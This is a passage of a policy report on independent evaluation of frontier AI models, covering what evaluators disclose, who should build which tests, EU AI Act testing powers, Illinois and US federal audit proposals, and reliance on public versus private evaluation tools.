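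The document leaves out much of what a frontier audit needs, including in-depth tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps people cause harm. Larkfield's hacking exercises, METR's long tasks and Apollo Research's tests for scheming all fall at least partly outside its scope. Members plan to work on agents next, according to the UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

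### What to publish and what to withhold

The Network's members have neither settled nor openly disputed how much evaluators should disclose. In their joint guidance, they note that keeping questions or answers private reduces contamination. They also ask evaluators to inspect test questions by hand where possible, which outsiders cannot do if the questions are secret.

Canada's institute has argued for "maximum transparency" about a test's purpose and methods. But it would let evaluators withhold data on hacking and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, along with details of successful attacks on safeguards. Under this approach, Larkfield's evaluator would publish its reasons for testing, its harness, its scoring rules and its error rates, but keep the exercises private.

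This works well when the dangerous material is easy to separate from the method. It is harder when describing the method would itself help an attacker, for example by revealing which prompts defeat a safeguard. Somebody also has to decide what is too dangerous to publish, and an evaluator could use danger as an excuse to hide a weak test. Members of the Network could reduce that risk by reviewing each other's withheld material and publishing whether they agreed with withholding it.

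### Who should build which test?

In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a proposal from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues consider four options for developing a test: a public institute builds it alone, a public institute builds it with hired experts, a public institute funds an outside organisation to build it, or an AI company builds it. They propose first identifying who is capable of building the test, then choosing the most suitable of them based on speed, independence and whether others could detect a faulty test.

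The proposal's abstract refers to nine criteria, but the text numbers only eight. The ninth may be how uncertain the risk is, which Thurnherr and colleagues also consider in their worked examples. The table applies all nine to a test of whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon, and to an ordinary programming test. Thurnherr and colleagues discuss the biological test but give no example of an ordinary programming test, so the programming column is this report's application of their criteria.

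| Criterion | Biological-weapons test | Programming test |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise in the risk | Rare, and partly inside government | Common |
| Sensitive information | Possibly classified | None |
| Urgency | High if no good test exists | Low, since many tests exist |
| Importance of preventing harm | Very high, so conflicts of interest matter more | Usually low |
| Access to the model | Extensive, including its internals | An ordinary API |
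| Cost | High | Moderate |
| Expertise in testing methods | High | Moderate |
| Ease of checking the test | Low, because few people may see it | High, because a computer can run the answers |
| Uncertainty about the risk | Medium | Low |

Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that public institutes build the biological test themselves. For a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons by explaining unclassified information, they instead recommend that governments fund several outside organisations, and perhaps require AI companies to build tests that others can verify. They recommend the same for testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks, when the test needs only ordinary access.

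The criteria favour whoever can build a good programming test cheaply, including a lab, because others can read the questions, run the answers and notice if the test overstates the ability of the lab's model. But if a lab uses the test under its safety policy to decide whether a model could automate AI research, the lab would benefit from a low score. An outside organisation should then build the test or at least choose the questions.

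The criteria can also conflict. The lab that could build an urgently needed biological test fastest might also have the most to gain from a reassuring result. Thurnherr and colleagues give urgency more weight when harm could come soon and no adequate test exists, but they set no general rule for weighing speed against independence. In such a case, a public institute could use the lab's test until it has built its own.

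The proposal covers who develops a test but barely addresses who owns it afterwards. The developer and the owner can be different organisations, as with FrontierMath. A government that pays for a private test should therefore secure the right to keep using it, inspect it and lend it to another evaluator, even if the developer is sold.

### The EU's powers to test models

The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose AI models or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission drafted detailed rules for these evaluations in March 2026 and adopted them on 20 July as *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*. They took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

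The rules let the Commission demand much deeper access than most private evaluators receive. It can ask for the model's weights, its source code, the computers that host it and every level of access the developer's employees have. The developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede the test. Fines for breaking the rules can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

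The Commission can also make a developer switch off any logging that would record the evaluation, which helps keep private questions hidden from the lab. The power covers only the Commission's own evaluations, so SecureBio or METR could not use it in a test arranged privately with a lab.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) argues that the draft's independence rules are weaker than those of comparable EU agencies. The European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked in the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare interests going back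 five years.

Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, proposed letting people with recent ties to AI companies become evaluators until August 2028, because so few others are qualified. The final rules include a declaration of interests and a power to dismiss experts who lose their independence, both of which he asked for. Their chapter on evaluations omits his proposals that the Commission publish a summary of its findings and that experts wait 12 months before joining an AI company.

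A separate Code of Practice covers tests that developers arrange. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* describes it as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. They must also give those evaluators adequate access, which can include a model's internal activations and the version with the fewest safeguards.

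The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises two exceptions to the rule requiring outside evaluators. A company can skip them if its model is comparably safe to one already assessed, or if it cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The second exception is understandable, but it weakens the rule most in fields with the fewest evaluators, such as biological weapons. A company could also fail to find an evaluator because it offered unattractive terms, so any company using this exception should have to publish which organisations it approached and what it offered them.

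### State audits and the federal FRONTIER Act

In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but neither requires an outside audit. New York's legislature had passed an audit requirement. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says it was dropped during negotiations that the industry heavily influenced.

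Illinois used the same template and kept the audit requirement, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. SB 315, signed in July 2026, applies the requirement to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will need an independent audit every year from January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). DLA Piper (2026) notes that auditors will have access to all the materials they need, but no state body has an explicit right to see an unredacted report.

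The Illinois audit checks whether a company followed its own safety plan, so a company whose plan specifies a weak evaluation harness can still pass.

Illinois auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Financial auditors have such standards for checking records and controls, but there are none for judging tests of dangerous abilities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly criticizes OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules for relying on evaluation methods that "do not yet exist". Illinois has until 2028 to adopt better standards, and the Network's guidance could supply some of them.

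The proposed federal law, the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would add a check on whether the plan itself is good enough. It has two levels of outside review:

- Developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would need an annual compliance audit, much like the one in Illinois.
- Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). It would judge whether the company's safeguards are adequate, including for models used only internally, and report at least every six months.

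An organisation seeking a licence would have to describe the "benchmarks, technologies, metrics, and methodologies" it plans to use and how it will keep them up to date. A new official in the Commerce Department would approve the plan and revoke the licence if the methods became obsolete. The official could therefore reject a private tool before anyone relied on it. The licensing provisions do not require the IVO to publish its plan, so outsiders might still know little about the tool.

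The bill draws on the idea of "regulatory markets", which the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark proposed in 2023. In these markets, the government sets the goals and licensed private regulators compete to achieve them. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, argues that such a market would attract engineers from AI companies, insurers and public institutes, and that each verifier would build a track record.

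However, the developer would choose its own verifier, as polluting plants in Gujarat chose their auditors. Competition could reward the verifier that is easiest to satisfy. The bill has some protections against this. The IVO must send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer cannot edit it first. An IVO can also lose its licence if a model it verified proves unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But a lenient verifier could stay in business for years if no disaster exposed its mistakes.

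The government could counter this by using its power under the bill to order extra assessments that reproduce or validate earlier findings. These would resemble the surprise re-checks in Gujarat, especially if the government assigned a different IVO. The second IVO might need the first one's private tools. The government could see the materials behind the first report, but the bill does not say whether it could share them with a competitor.

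The bill also protects IVOs from most lawsuits over disasters caused by models they assessed, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. This removes one reason for IVOs to be careful, although Fathom argues that unlimited liability discourages evaluators from entering the field. A cap on damages might preserve some of that incentive without keeping evaluators out.

The House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it became law, it would stop states from imposing new obligations on transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) identifies the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of this provision.

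### Do these rules cover who owns the tools?

| Law or proposal | Independence | Access | Requirements that affect tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions | Can include internals and versions with few safeguards | Tests must be valid and reproducible |
| European Commission's own evaluations | Review of ties over at least 12 months | Up to the weights and employee-level access | The Commission can have logging switched off |
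| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No outside audit required | No outside audit required | No outside audit required |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditor | All materials reasonably necessary | Generally accepted standards and best practices |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | Materials, staff and systems, though the lab may restrict copying and notes | The report must describe the methods |
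| FRONTIER Act, licensed verifier | Proven independence from the AI industry | Unredacted materials, staff and systems | The government approves the methods in advance |

None of these measures appears to directly regulate who owns an evaluator's tools. The EU rules require the Commission to consider whether an expert shares resources with an AI company. That could cover an expert who depends on a lab's harness or free computing, but the rules do not mention either. The Code's requirement that tests be reproducible could also discourage private tools that other evaluators cannot use.

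Under the FRONTIER Act, a subcontractor that carries out part of an assessment must meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as the IVO. A vendor that runs the grading would probably count as a subcontractor, but one that only licenses its grading software might not, even if a lab owned most of its shares. The licensing regulations could close this gap by making every applicant list each tool's owner, the owner's ties to AI companies, and who can change the tool.

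### The case against relying on public tools

Public questions leak into training data, which is a good reason to keep some questions secret, but not the harness or the marking rules. An evaluator can run private questions in Inspect, and a public body can keep its own questions sealed, as NIST does. Secrecy is harder for academic groups, which often need to publish their tests so that others can use them. They can hold back some of the questions or write new ones regularly.

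Public bodies may also update their tools too slowly. The Network took about 20 months from its founding to its first guidance, which largely leaves out agents. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that government agencies avoid risky projects and build expertise slowly in new fields, while private companies can experiment. Private owners can also be slow to correct errors. FrontierMath's owners and developers took a year and a half to fix errors in two-fifths of its problems. An outsider who finds a fault in open-source software can repair a copy immediately.

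That advantage depends on people looking for faults, and a fault in a popular tool can affect many evaluators at once. Evaluators should therefore repeat a sample of important tests in a second harness, even when the first is public and well tested.

Skills and computing are harder to supply than software. Stan reports that the EU unit responsible for evaluating models has 36 staff. Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI uses six people for four months, or two person-years of work if they are all full-time. If all 36 EU staff did nothing else, they could complete about 18 such assessments a year. The real number would be much lower because they also handle documents, complaints and legal proceedings.

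A shortage of computing power can reduce the accuracy of an evaluator's results as well as their number. In long hacking exercises like the UK AISI's, a public evaluator with only a small token budget would underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do. The Network acknowledges that it is still unclear whether running cheaper versions of tests is good practice.

France's institute recommends that evaluators with limited resources first ask which results would change a decision, then run quick tests to see where deeper work is worthwhile. This is a sensible way to choose which risks to study, but a quick test that finds nothing is weak evidence of safety. Governments can also hire outside experts, as the EU rules allow, or divide the work so that each institute specialises. Either approach needs more trained people than the field now has.

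Public evaluators face political pressure too. A government that wants to attract AI companies may not want its institute to embarrass them, and a new government can change an institute's priorities or cut its budget. In recent years, the US AI Safety Institute became CAISI, and the international network dropped "Safety" from its name. These changes show that governments can redefine what these bodies are for, though they don't show that anyone altered a test result.

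Thurnherr and colleagues warn that a public institute could become a "single point of failure" if it lost its funding, and recommend also supporting a range of private evaluators. Open-source tools offer some protection, since others could keep maintaining Inspect if the British government stopped, but the institute's staff, access to classified information and agreements with labs would be harder to replace.

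Public evaluators, like private ones, may depend on labs for access. A lab that cooperates voluntarily with the UK AISI can give it a weaker version of a model or only a few days for testing. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that governments negotiate access on behalf of private evaluators. This would help small organisations, but labs could still refuse.

The best reply to this objection is that the EU can fine a developer that refuses the Commission access. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission has started to enforce the AI Act and was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November. But testing a company's model is much harder than questioning the company. To use its full powers, the Commission will need a harness that can draw out a model's abilities and people who can work with its weights, and it may have to get both from private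 evaluators.
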